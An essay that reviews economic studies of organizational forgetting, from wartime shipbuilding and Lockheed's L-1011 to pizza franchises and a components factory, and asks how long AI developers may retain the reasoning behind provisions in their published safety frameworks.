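# How fast organizations forget, and what that predicts for the reasoning behind AI developers' safety policies

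## Learning curves, organizational memory and AI safety policies

Organizational forgetting is an organization's loss of knowledge it once had. It can happen without any individual forgetting anything. If the only welder who knows how to fit a certain joint retires, the shipyard loses that knowledge even if she remembers it perfectly. Economists and management researchers have looked for such losses mostly in production records from shipyards, aircraft plants, car factories and some service firms. Their estimates range from no loss at all to the loss of nearly all of a firm's know-how within a year. Other researchers study whether organizations lose knowledge by accident or discard it on purpose.

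AI developers have a version of this problem. Since 2023, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published safety policies, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. The people who wrote the rules had reasons for writing each one as they did, and some of those people have left or will leave. No known study has measured how long an AI developer's staff remember such reasons after that, so any answer is an inference from industries where researchers have measured forgetting.

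### The learning curve

The measurement of forgetting grew out of the measurement of learning. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of aeroplanes against the number already built. Labour per aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the cumulative number doubled. Engineers came to speak of a "20 percent learning curve", as Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, recounts, and economists now usually write the relationship like this:

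L = A × E^b

L is the labour that one unit takes, A is the labour for the first unit, and E, for "experience", is the number of units built so far. The exponent b is negative and sets how steeply labour falls. It is about −0.32 when labour falls by 20 percent with each doubling of E. If the first aeroplane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The savings slow down because each doubling needs more aeroplanes than the last. Going from the fourth to the eighth takes four more aeroplanes, but the same proportional saving after the 500th takes 500 more.

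The US Government Accountability Office's *Cumulative Average Formulation* associates Wright's name with a rule that applies the same formula to the average cost of all units so far. Under that rule, the first two aeroplanes average 80,000 hours, so the second alone takes 60,000. The calculations below instead apply the formula to the cost of each unit.

Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* uses the records of Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle to study wartime production of the B-17 bomber. The five aeroplanes delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. Wright's formula, fitted to the monthly data, gives a 27.9 percent fall in labour hours per aeroplane with each doubling of cumulative output, though Mishina distrusts the simple fit because its errors are correlated from month to month.

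It is hard to tell how much of a fall like this is learning. Wright listed several causes: workers grew more proficient, fewer design changes interrupted them, machine set-up time was spread over more aeroplanes, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. Mishina points out that these match, almost item by item, the benefits Adam Smith attributed to the division of labour, which depend on how fast a factory produces and need no accumulated experience. Since the rate of output and the cumulative total usually rise together, statistical analysis can seldom separate their effects. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, groups Wright's causes into three and accepts only one as unambiguously organizational learning. Using data from the Second World War, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and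 the rest to a trend over time that was independent of experience.

Rising costs are uncertain evidence of lost knowledge, as the end of the B-17 programme shows. Between August and December 1944, labour per aeroplane rose 39 percent, from 15,316 hours to 21,357. Under Wright's formula, it should have kept falling because cumulative output was still growing. Forgetting could explain the rise, but the plant was also cutting output and converting to a newer bomber, the B-29. Either change could have raised labour hours without any loss of know-how.

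### When experience wears off

Wright's measure of experience, E, can only grow. A bomber built in 1941 counts as much as one built last week, and a plant that shut for ten years would reopen with the same E. Benkard finds this implausible for Boeing's 747. The company built the planes rapidly in the early 1970s, but few of the workers from that time were likely to be there 25 years later, and recent production surely matters more to current costs.

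Researchers who want to allow for this replace E with a stock of knowledge, K, that can shrink:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock in period t, and q(t) is the new experience gained in that period, usually measured as the number of units produced. The knowledge retention rate, λ (lambda), is the share of the stock that survives from one period to the next. If λ is 1, the stock equals cumulative output and the model reduces to Wright's curve. If λ is below 1, older output counts for less. Last period's output is weighted by λ, the output of the period before by λ², and so on. This gradual decline is called knowledge depreciation. A firm could keep every employee and still have a low λ if people lost skills they no longer practised, so λ is different from staff retention.

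An invented example helps. Suppose a workshop has a λ of 0.9 a month and stops work altogether. After one month it has 90 percent of its stock, after two months 81 percent, and after n months λ^n. After a year 28 percent is left. The half-life, the time in which half of an unreplenished stock disappears, is the n at which λ^n equals one half:

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln λ

For this workshop that comes to about 6.6 months.

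Now suppose the workshop starts from nothing and makes one unit every month. Its stock goes from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71, and the gains get smaller, because each month it loses a tenth of a larger stock. At a stock of 10 it loses one unit's worth of experience a month and gains one, so it stays there. The general formula for this steady state, with constant output q, is

K = q / (1 − λ)

The workshop reaches 7.2 after one year and 9.2 after two. After fifty years of steady practice it would still have 10. If it then took a year off, it would drop to 2.8, and another year of normal work would bring it back only to 8.

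Small differences in λ have large effects over a year or more:

| λ per month | Left after a year without practice | Half-life | Steady stock at one unit a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 89% | 69 months | 100 |
| 0.95 | 54% | 13.5 months | 20 |
| 0.90 | 28% | 6.6 months | 10 |
| 0.75 | 3% | 2.4 months | 4 |

A λ of 0.9 gives a half-life of 6.6 years only if λ is measured per year, so a retention rate quoted without its period is close to meaningless.

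A loss of knowledge also differs in size from the loss of performance that follows from it. On a 20 percent learning curve, if the workshop's stock of knowledge falls from 10 to 2.8, a loss of 72 percent, labour per unit rises by about 50 percent, for example from 100 hours to 150.

Nobody can observe K directly, so researchers estimate the learning exponent b and λ by finding the pair of values that best fits the labour hours and output. When production is smooth, many pairs fit about equally well. Benkard gives the example of military data that would be consistent with either a 20 percent learning rate and no forgetting, or a 25 percent learning rate and 5 percent forgetting. Researchers can distinguish between such pairs when output collapses and then recovers, because only a firm that forgets should come back less efficient than it was. This is why they are interested in producers with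 erratic output, such as Lockheed, which built anywhere from 4 to 42 of its L-1011 airliners a year.

### Where an organization keeps what it knows

The equation has one λ for the whole firm and leaves open where the knowledge was. For that, the usual starting point is a 1991 article by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson, *Organizational Memory*, which names five places inside an organization and one outside it:

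- individuals, with their own recollections, and the files and notes they keep to help them
- culture, meaning the shared language, stories and ways of seeing things that people pass on to newcomers
- transformations, the procedures that turn an input into an output, from assembling a wing to processing an insurance claim
- structures, the roles that people occupy and what others expect of whoever occupies them
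- ecology, the physical layout of the workplace
- external archives, such as former employees, regulators, competitors and the press, who keep knowledge of the organization's past that it may no longer have itself

When the question is about written policies, it makes sense to count documents as a separate store of organizational memory, though Walsh and Ungson treat them mainly as aids to memory.

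These stores of knowledge may decay at different rates. Layoffs remove individuals but leave the floor plan unchanged. Benkard argues that in aircraft production, where people do most of the work by hand, experience is held mainly by the workforce. Layoffs then remove that experience, and when orders recover, the firm often cannot get the same workers back and has to train new ones. In semiconductor or chemical plants, learning comes more from engineers who keep adjusting the process, and it seems reasonable to expect more of that learning to stay in the process after the engineers leave. If so, an estimate of λ from one industry is a guide to another only to the extent that both keep their knowledge in similar places. This seriously limits how far estimates from shipyards can be applied to policy teams.

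### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and helped originate the idea of safety frameworks. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires the largest developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

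Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds. The developer describes a capability that would make severe harm more likely, such as helping someone with basic training make a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that capability and commits to stronger safeguards if a model has it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, the developer may not release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. Safeguards mainly either protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, or limit what users can get the model to do.

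METR found that all twelve frameworks included measures to limit misuse after release, some form of oversight and some provision for updating the policy. They differed on other points. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight named conditions under which the company would halt development of a model.

Developers sometimes state a rule's purpose next to the rule. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for "alert thresholds", which evaluators use as an early warning, and explains in the same sentence that a model might otherwise reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Often, though, the rule and the reason are further apart. "Reason" here means all the policy reasoning behind a provision: the danger it addresses, the evidence its drafters used, and the alternatives they rejected.

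One provision in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in its ninth published version, shows the gap between a rule's text and its purpose. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose and its safeguards against them. The company may remove sensitive details from the public version, but in the policy's governance section it promises to share the final, unredacted report with "a large number of Anthropic employees (at least 200)". A reader who had only this provision might think it was meant to keep staff informed.

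The purpose of having 200 readers is in a different section, on outside review. Anthropic must bring in an external reviewer if a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the company's oversight trust decides whether they are that heavy. Employees who have read the full report can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. The 200 readers are therefore a check against the company wrongly deciding that a report's redactions are too light to require outside review.

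That explains the danger, but the company doesn't say in either passage why it chose 200 rather than 50 or 1,000, or what other checks it considered.

Suppose that in a few years a manager who knows only the sentence about 200 employees starts to worry about leaks. She might cut the number to 40, or she might keep it at 200 but pick people from the sales department, few of whom could tell whether a missing paragraph about model evaluations mattered. A manager who knew what the readers were for would reject the sales department plan, but she might defend the cut to 40 if those 40 were researchers who understood the evaluations and felt free to complain. To judge whether 40 was enough, she would need to know why the drafters chose 200, and she might have to find one of them and ask.

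## The case that know-how fades within months or years

The best-known evidence that organizations forget fast comes from American shipyards in the Second World War. In 1941 the US Maritime Commission began a vast expansion of the merchant fleet, for which 16 yards built about 2,700 cargo vessels, nearly all of them Liberty ships of a single type. Economists often study the programme because so many yards built the same ship and kept records. *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* (Bongers, 2017) reviews the results, including an early study in which the labour needed per ship fell by 55 percent between December 1941 and December 1944.

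Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple wanted to know whether the yards kept what they had learned. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), they used monthly data from 13 of the yards to estimate a production function, an equation that relates what a yard produced to what it had to work with. In simplified form it looks like this:

log output = a + α log labour + β log capital + γ log K

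The equation includes labour and capital so that output a yard gains by hiring more welders or buying more equipment isn't counted as learning. K is the depreciating stock of knowledge, with λ measured per month. Any extra output associated with a larger K counts as the effect of experience, and γ measures the size of that effect.

The estimated λ was 0.75 a month, which leaves 3.2 percent of the knowledge stock after a year without new production. The plausible range for λ was about 0.65 to 0.85, which would leave anywhere from under 1 percent to about 14 percent. Even at a yard that works at a steady pace for years, a λ of 0.75 means that 82 percent of the knowledge stock at any time comes from the last six months' ships.

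In the Liberty ship data, cumulative output added nothing to the predictions once K was in the equation. Suppose two yards have equal workforces and equipment, and each has built 40 ships. The first built ten a month over the past four months. The second did the same but then stood idle for eight months. Cumulative output is 40 for both, while K, with a λ of 0.75, is about 27 for the first yard and under 3 for the second. If the older ships still made a yard more productive, the second yard would do better than its K implied, and adding cumulative output would have improved the predictions. Cumulative output probably predicted well in earlier studies because a yard with a large total had usually built a lot recently too.

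The figure of 3.2 percent isn't enough on its own to make the case, because Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used archive records to estimate much lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero. Wartime shipbuilding was also an unusual business, but two of the three researchers found rapid loss in a very different one. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, collected weekly data for a year and a half from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, all franchises of one corporation, owned by ten franchisees. Unit costs fell significantly as the stores gained experience, but the knowledge behind the savings depreciated rapidly.

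Knowledge also passed between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners. The corporation presumably gave every franchisee the same written procedures. If so, most of what the stores learned was not in those procedures, and people passed it on only when they had reason to talk to each other.

How fast experience was lost depends on whether λ is a monthly or a weekly rate. Benkard notes in a footnote that the ship and pizza studies put λ between 0.75 and 0.85, and takes this to mean that firms kept only 5 to 15 percent of their experience from one year to the next. That reading treats both rates as monthly. The pizza data were weekly, and if λ was weekly too, the loss was far faster. Even at 0.85 a week, half the stock of experience would be gone in a little over four weeks and almost all of it within a year. This stock covers only what shows up as lower costs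 when a store has been busy, so losing it doesn't mean that staff forgot how to make a pizza.

### Lockheed's L-1011

Argote and Epple had also suggested that Lockheed's L-1011 airliner was a likely case of forgetting, because output swung widely and workers changed jobs often. Benkard tested the idea with unusually good data. Lockheed built 250 of the planes between 1970 and 1984, and its records give the direct labour hours for each of the first 238.

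The first 112 planes follow an ordinary learning curve: labour per plane fell by 30 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. Plane 112, which Lockheed built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of the hours for the first. After that, the hours per plane rose, which Wright's formula can't account for. When Benkard fitted the formula to all 238 planes, the estimated learning rate dropped to 18 percent and the fit was poor.

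Benkard then added one parameter, λ, to let experience depreciate. One measure of the model's fit is the sum of the squared gaps between actual and predicted labour for each plane, in logarithms. Predicting the average for every plane gives a total of 33.7. Benkard's model gives 12.9 without forgetting and 2.9 with it, so adding λ cut the unexplained share from 38 percent to 9 percent. With forgetting, the model also reproduced both turning points, the low at plane 112 and the later peak.

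The first estimate of λ was 0.952 a month, but Benkard preferred a version of the model that allowed for a change in the product. In 1978 Lockheed began to build the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment and galley. Benkard estimated that about 70 percent of the experience from building one variant carried over to the other. By that estimate, the first of the new planes took about 25 percent more labour than another standard L-1011 would have taken at that point. Performance fell without any forgetting, because part of what the workers knew about building the old plane was of no use on the new one.

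The new variant arrived while labour hours were already rising, so a model that omits it counts some of the extra work as forgetting. With the variant included, λ rose to 0.960 and the unexplained total fell to 2.3. A λ of 0.96 a month leaves 61 percent of the stock of know-how after a year, a half-life of 17 months. On Benkard's learning curve, a firm that lost 39 percent of its stock would need about 36 percent more labour for its next plane.

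Estimates of this kind can wrongly attribute productivity gains to experience. A plant that is doing well for an unrelated reason, such as an able manager, may charge less, sell more and so build up a larger K. Productivity and K would then rise together even if experience had no effect. To address this, Benkard relied on changes in output caused by outside events that Lockheed could hardly influence, such as movements in world GDP, the oil price and the price of aluminium.

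### Other reasons the hours might have risen

The machinists' strike at Lockheed probably does not explain the rise in labour hours. The union struck in the last three months of 1977, at about the time the company was building planes 148 to 150, but the hours did not peak until plane 181, which was finished in March 1980. Output was already very low because of a slump in air travel, so the strike hardly affected the production schedule. The settlement left the union's contract much as it had been, so a lasting effect on working methods is unlikely. Benkard tried several ways of adding the strike to the equation, and none of them explained the rise.

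The timing of changes in Lockheed's hours per plane counts against two alternatives to forgetting. The first is that Lockheed was building too few planes at a time. When the line moves slowly, each worker has to do more different jobs and gets less good at each, so hours per plane should fall as output rises. They did in the first half of the data, but in the second half hours and output rose and fell together. Allowing for the speed of the line reduced the unexplained total only to 11.0. The second is labour hoarding, where a firm keeps idle workers on during a slump and charges their time to the few planes it is making. Hours per plane should then have been highest when output was lowest, but they peaked when output reached its second high.

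Newspapers at the time reported that Lockheed was struggling to increase production after 1978, so Benkard also tested for adjustment costs, the expense of changing the rate of output. He found weak evidence that speeding up raised labour hours, but it disappeared once the model included forgetting. The two explanations are hard to separate, since speeding up is expensive partly because new workers have to learn what the laid-off ones knew.

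The strongest alternative to forgetting is joint production. Lockheed may have become less efficient because it was building two rather different planes on one line. When Benkard left out forgetting and instead added a fixed penalty for every plane built after the L-1011-500 was introduced, the unexplained total fell to 2.4. That is slightly better than the model with forgetting but no adjustment for the new variant (2.9) and almost as good as the preferred model (2.3), so we can't tell from the fit which explanation is right.

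Benkard rejected joint production as the explanation because of the timing. Labour hours began to rise before the new variant, the L-1011-500, existed. The variant then took more and more labour to build for about two years after its introduction, although Lockheed was making the same mix of planes and increasing its output. A fixed penalty for joint production would have raised hours once and left them there, so it can't account for the early rise or the later peak.

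Forgetting is consistent with those two years even though output was rising, because a firm's stock of experience grows only if new production exceeds the loss. With a λ of 0.96, a firm whose stock is equivalent to 60 planes loses the equivalent of 2.4 planes a month. If it raises output from one plane a month to two, its stock still shrinks, and each plane still takes more labour than the last.

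Benkard also estimated forgetting and the penalty for joint production in the same equation. The penalty fell from 0.55 to about zero, but its standard error was 1.92, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.55. The argument against joint production as the explanation therefore rests on the timing, which is good evidence but comes from one product at one company.

Engineers studied aircraft learning curves for decades without noticing such strong forgetting, and Benkard's plausible explanation is that steady production hides it. In a simulation where Lockheed built 20 planes every year, the model with forgetting produced what looked like an ordinary learning curve, except that it eventually levelled off. Most of the older studies used military programmes, which tended to run smoothly, so their failure to detect forgetting is weak evidence against it.

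### Fighters, ambulances and salted cod

Bongers later looked for forgetting in the production of three American fighters, Boeing's F/A-18E/F Super Hornet and Lockheed Martin's F-22A and F-35A. The study used annual figures from US defence budgets. These give the "flyaway cost" instead of labour hours, which is roughly the cost of building one aircraft, excluding research, development and later maintenance. For the Super Hornet, Bongers estimated a λ of 0.072 a year, meaning only 7.2 percent of experience survives from one year to the next. The monthly equivalent is about 0.80, close to the estimate for the Liberty ships.

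Bongers concludes that for the other two fighters all experience disappears within a year, because the estimates of λ are not significantly different from zero, but this doesn't follow. The F-22A estimate is 2.5, which would mean that unused knowledge more than doubled every year, and its standard error is 5.5, so it is compatible with both total forgetting and none. The F-35A estimate is 0.18 in one version of the equation and slightly below zero in another, where the standard error is 2.9. With only nine or ten years of purchases for each aircraft, a precise estimate was unlikely.

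The Super Hornet estimate is much more precise, but it may not measure knowledge. When λ is as low as 0.072, K is little more than the current year's order. Suppose the navy has been buying the same number of aircraft every year. Under Bongers's equation, halving one year's order would raise the cost of each aircraft that year by about 37 percent. If the navy bought none for a year and then went back to its usual order, the cost would be less than 4 percent higher than before the gap. Forgetting should do the most damage after a shutdown, so this pattern looks more like a factory spreading its overheads over fewer aircraft when orders fall.

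Bongers also fitted Wright's formula with the yearly production rate added and no forgetting. This model accounts for 97 percent of the variation in the Super Hornet's cost, while the forgetting model, which has the same number of parameters, accounts for 94 percent. The fighter data are therefore weaker evidence for rapid forgetting than the figure of 7.2 percent suggests.

A study of ambulance companies provides better evidence. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records of ambulance runs for injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. They could link each run to individual paramedics, so they didn't have to infer what people knew from a company's total output. They found that the companies did forget, partly because paramedics' skills decayed and partly because experienced people left. Ambulance companies also don't control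 how many people are injured, so there is less risk of mistaking a company's success for the effect of its experience.

López and Suñé, in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, studied a production line where workers cut up salted cod from the Faroe Islands. For about a year they recorded who worked each shift, while the equipment, layout and supervisors stayed the same. Usually about three permanent employees did the cutting, but at busy times the company added others, many of them temporary, for a total of six to ten. The newcomers were wary of the fast-moving blade and worked slowly, and productivity fell even though the line's cumulative output was still growing.

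López and Suñé call this forgetting because average experience on the line fell. But the permanent workers could still cut cod as well as before, and the firm had diluted its experience without losing anything it once knew. In an equation with a single K for the whole firm, such dilution can look like depreciation, so some of the forgetting in other studies may be an ordinary effect of expansion.

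Management scholars still widely assume that knowledge fades. Gerlach and Lange (2026), for example, start *Fading Memories* from the premise that organizational knowledge "naturally depreciates over time" and ask how machine learning affects the process. They regard older, rule-based software as a stable store that slows the loss. Their article doesn't add a new measurement of that loss.

### Why the estimates differ so much

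Put on a common footing, the three main estimates look like this:

| Product | Estimated λ | Half-life | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | 0.75 a month | 2.4 months | 3% |
| Super Hornet | 0.072 a year | 3.2 months | 7% |
| L-1011 | 0.96 a month | 17 months | 61% |

Slow production may help explain why Lockheed forgot at all, but it doesn't fit the order of the estimates. Benkard and Bongers both suggest that aircraft makers forget a lot because they build so few planes. Work on a single assembly of the L-1011 could take four weeks, so some workers seldom repeated a task. Lockheed built about 20 L-1011s a year on average, while the US bought about 33 Super Hornets a year, and the Liberty yards launched ships much faster than either. If slow production were the main cause, Lockheed should have forgotten the most, but it seems to have forgotten the least.

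Staffing doesn't explain the order well either. Lockheed's contract with the machinists gave senior workers "displacement rights" to claim a better job when one opened up and to take a less senior colleague's job in a layoff. One opening could set off as many as ten job changes, each putting someone into unfamiliar work. That should have made Lockheed forget faster than most manufacturers. The wartime yards also had plenty of hiring and firing, but Argote and her colleagues found no significant effect on productivity.

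The kind of work may matter more. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (Bailey, 1989) distinguishes procedural tasks, such as operating a computer, from continuous control tasks, such as riding a bicycle, where people may forget almost nothing. Bailey paid volunteers to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then had them do it again up to 114 days later. David and Brachet cite this experiment as evidence that how much people forget depends mainly on how much they had learned and how long they have been away.

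They also cite research finding that people lost speed sooner than accuracy, and that skills decayed most on tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. Most studies of organizational forgetting deal with such tasks, and labour hours largely measure speed, so the estimates may capture the part of know-how that fades fastest. This would help explain why the losses are large in general, but it does little to explain the gap between ships and airliners, since building either is assembly work.

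Much of that gap probably comes from factors left out of the equations. If a researcher omits something that makes a firm less productive, the estimate of λ falls and the firm appears to forget faster. Benkard's λ rose when the model allowed for the L-1011-500, and Thompson found lower rates of forgetting for the Liberty ships because his data let him allow for changes in what the yards were building. Annual prices for fighters leave even more room for such errors. Benkard had labour hours for each plane and a manufacturer that rarely changed its methods once production had started, so there were fewer omitted factors to distort his estimate. As a single figure for this side of the debate, a half-life of about a year and a half is easier to defend than one of two or three months.

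Even that figure may not apply widely. Benkard doubted that forgetting was important in every industry where firms learn from experience. By 2000, researchers had documented it only in shipbuilding, aircraft manufacturing and service franchises, which all relied heavily on labour, had fairly high turnover and seemed to learn mainly through individual workers. Benkard also suspected that a firm had some control over its λ, for example by keeping underused workers through a slump or arranging to rehire those it laid off.

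## The case that firms forget little

The best-known evidence that firms forget little also comes from the Liberty ships. Thompson rebuilt the shipyard figures from original records in the National Archives and found rates of forgetting that were "much smaller than previously reported" and "may well be zero".

A more exact figure is available only secondhand. The blogger kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, *The Infinite Alphabet*, which puts Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6 percent a month. Hidalgo adds that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, but that is true only near the top of the range. At 6 percent a month, a yard keeps 48 percent of its knowledge after a year, while at 3 percent it keeps 69 percent and takes almost two years to lose half. The range also excludes zero, which Thompson didn't rule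 out.

If Hidalgo's figure is about right, the Liberty shipyards and Lockheed forgot at much the same speed. Benkard's λ of 0.96 a month for the L-1011 is a loss of 4 percent a month, well inside the range. The original estimate of 25 percent a month for the ships would then be the outlier.

### How missing data can look like forgetting

Researchers infer a firm's stock of knowledge from the labour it uses per unit, which responds only weakly to experience. On a 20 percent learning curve, losing half the stock raises labour per unit by 25 percent. Suppose a shipyard forgets nothing but switches to a ship that takes 25 percent more work. A researcher who doesn't know about the switch sees the same rise in hours and may conclude that the yard has lost half its experience. If the switch took three months, that mistake would imply a λ of about 0.79 a month, close to the original estimate for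 the Liberty ships.

Smaller errors matter too. On the same learning curve, an unexplained rise in labour translates into an apparent loss of knowledge like this:

| Unexplained rise in labour per unit | Apparent loss of knowledge |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 72% |

This is why Thompson's records of what each yard was building matter. Changing products can also add more labor than the new design itself requires, because workers may apply old habits where they no longer fit. How much it adds depends on the workers' experience. *The Persistence of Learning and Acquisition Strategies* (Watkins, 2001) reports from observation of US Army plants that moving a hole or changing its size hardly slowed an experienced machine operator, while minor changes of any kind tended to disrupt inexperienced ones. A yard that changes its design while it is hiring could therefore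 appear to have forgotten a lot.

Unrecorded investment can lower the estimate of λ. In a 2001 article, Thompson found that studies of the Liberty ships had missed a lot of investment in the yards. Suppose a yard gets new cranes in March and the researcher has no record of them. The yard builds more ships in March and again in April. To the researcher, April's high output looks like a result of experience gained in March. The previous year's ships, built without the cranes, are little help in predicting April's output, so the model fits best with a low λ, which gives old ships little weight.

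The equation that Argote and her colleagues used for the Liberty ships is especially prone to this error, because with a low λ it predicts a yard's output mainly from that yard's output in the previous few months. Any unrecorded factor that lasts several months, such as a reliable supply of steel, makes recent output a good predictor and so lowers the estimate of λ.

Thompson's 2001 article also found that the yards had gained some of their productivity by letting quality fall. A yard that rushes its welding saves hours. If it later takes the time to weld properly, its ships improve but its hours rise, and a researcher who counts only hours and ships will conclude that it has forgotten something.

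Missing data can also hide forgetting. If a plant's machines get steadily better while its workers lose old skills, the two effects may cancel out, leaving the estimate of λ near 1. A finding of no forgetting therefore needs the same checks as one of rapid forgetting.

### A factory with no measurable loss

*Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) had the data for many of these checks. Two of the four researchers, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple, had also worked on the 1990 study of the Liberty ships, so hostility to the idea of forgetting is unlikely to explain the result.

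One study examined an American-owned factory that makes high-technology hardware components in a developing country. Company records of shipments and the number of line workers provided 461 weeks of data from 2001 to 2011. The factory made five generations of one main product and 14 other kinds of product. Customers also asked for their own versions, with special tests, different performance or just a label in another place, and these came to almost 7,000 part numbers.

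The special versions slowed production a good deal. Over the decade, the factory cut the number of versions of its main product per unit shipped by about 60 percent. Egelman and colleagues estimate that this reduction alone multiplied output by 2.2, while learning multiplied it by 3.4.

In their simpler models, which leave out this detail, each doubling of the factory's experience brought a smaller benefit than the one before. This slowdown disappeared once they added the number of special versions to the equation. A depreciating stock of knowledge also makes a learning curve level off, so a researcher without the part numbers could easily have reported forgetting at this factory.

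With the part numbers included, the estimated λ was 1.001 a week, with a standard error of 0.002. A λ above 1 would mean that knowledge grew by itself, but this estimate is indistinguishable from 1. The plausible range runs from about 0.997 to 1.005. At the bottom of that range, about 86 percent of the stock would remain after a year. Benkard's rate for Lockheed comes to about 0.991 a week, well below that range.

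Better machinery doesn't seem to have hidden any forgetting. The factory made no major capital investments in the period. Its engineers developed faster testing equipment, but accounting for this didn't change the learning estimates, and adding a general time trend left λ at about 1. No forgetting showed up even though newcomers increased the number of line workers fivefold.

The researchers suggest that the new testing methods helped the factory retain what it had learned. Engineers had used their production experience to redesign the equipment and procedures, so part of that experience no longer depended on anyone's memory.

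Growth may also have helped, by keeping the knowledge in use and by making any loss hard to detect. Weekly output rose more than 16-fold over the decade. If output rises by the same percentage every week, the depreciating stock and cumulative output eventually rise by that percentage too, whatever λ is, so the equation can't be used to tell them apart. Growth at this factory was uneven enough to allow a precise estimate. But with demand growing, the factory had little reason to lay off much of its workforce and later rebuild it, as Lockheed did in its slumps. The study is therefore good evidence that a busy factory can keep its knowledge, but much weaker evidence about an idle one.

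### Tanks and architects

Watkins looked at three American armoured vehicles whose orders fell sharply at times. If knowledge depreciates, a vehicle's price should rise when the army orders fewer, however many the maker has built before. Under Wright's formula, the price should keep falling as total output grows. After the Vietnam War, the army cut its orders for the M-113 personnel carrier and the M-60 tank. For the M-113, and later for the Abrams tank, the statistical model fitted best with λ set to 1, meaning no loss of knowledge from one production lot to the next. In both cases the price fell by about 9 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, after allowing for changes of vehicle model.

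For the M-60, the best fit was a λ of zero. Watkins counts this as consistent with the ordinary learning curve, because the M-60's price fell by only 0.1 percent with each doubling of experience. But if experience has no effect on price, the fit is the same however much experience the firm retains, so the M-60 isn't evidence for either side.

The other two vehicles provide only modest evidence. Watkins had prices instead of labour hours, and prices also depend on bargaining. The learning curve predicted changes in the Abrams's price well, but from 1981 the army tried to push down the contractor's costs, which could have lowered the price without any learning. Most of the variation in the M-113's price came from changes of model. The knowledge part of the equation accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation, which makes it hard to distinguish a λ of 1 from a somewhat lower one.

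A study of an architectural engineering firm is more relevant to written policies. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* (Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks, 2008) used seven years of data on the firm's projects and found that the firm became more productive with experience and that there was "virtually no depreciation of knowledge".

Of the measured evidence, this study comes closest to the work of a policy team, though it covers only one firm. Professional staff work in projects, and a design project normally leaves drawings, specifications and correspondence that a colleague can open years later, whereas a shipyard welder's knack for a difficult joint leaves no such record. If written records protect knowledge, one would expect to see that effect in an architectural engineering firm.

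But a λ near 1 doesn't show why the firm kept its knowledge. Its files might have been good, its senior people might have stayed, or a steady flow of similar projects might have kept everyone in practice. A company with good files that loses its senior people could count on the same result only if the files were the reason.

Boone and colleagues also found that learning sped up as the firm gained experience, which an ordinary learning curve doesn't allow for. The firm may have become better at learning, which is plausible if each project gave staff more past work to draw on. Or something else, such as the design software, may have improved over the seven years. Any such improvement that a model leaves out would look like extra learning and could also hide some forgetting.

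### The reply from Lockheed's records

The L-1011 is still the strongest evidence against these arguments. Labour hours per aircraft rose while Lockheed's cumulative output was growing, and Benkard's model fits that rise well with forgetting and badly without it.

Missing data are also a less convincing explanation for the L-1011 than for the Liberty ships, because Benkard had detailed records for each plane. Watkins, who otherwise defends the learning curve, concedes that it doesn't predict what happened to the L-1011 or to Boeing's 757, whose cost per plane also rose as production increased.

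The findings from the factory and Lockheed are consistent if forgetting depends on a firm's circumstances. The standard equation applies the same λ in busy and slack periods, but a firm might lose almost no knowledge while people use it every day, then lose a lot when it lays them off. A single λ for such a firm would average the two rates and depend on how many slumps the data covered. This would explain why forgetting was substantial at Lockheed, which had layoffs, and absent at a growing components factory.

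Researchers on both sides can accept much of this. Egelman and colleagues list six earlier studies that found significant depreciation, including studies of oil drilling in Texas and of orbital rockets, and two that found little or none, including Thompson's. They look to the kind of organization to explain the difference. Both sides can also agree that it is risky to estimate forgetting without knowing what the firm was making, as Benkard's and Thompson's results suggest.

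## The case that forgetting has several kinds, some deliberate

Production studies combine all loss of know-how into one number, λ, whatever the cause. Hours per unit might jump at one factory because it has just laid off its best welders, and at another because it has scrapped an old assembly method and its workers are still getting used to the new one. An economist could easily estimate the same λ for both, even though the second factory gave up only know-how it no longer wanted. Management researchers who study companies through visits and interviews tend to conclude that forgetting comes in several kinds with different causes, which would mean that no single rate describes it.

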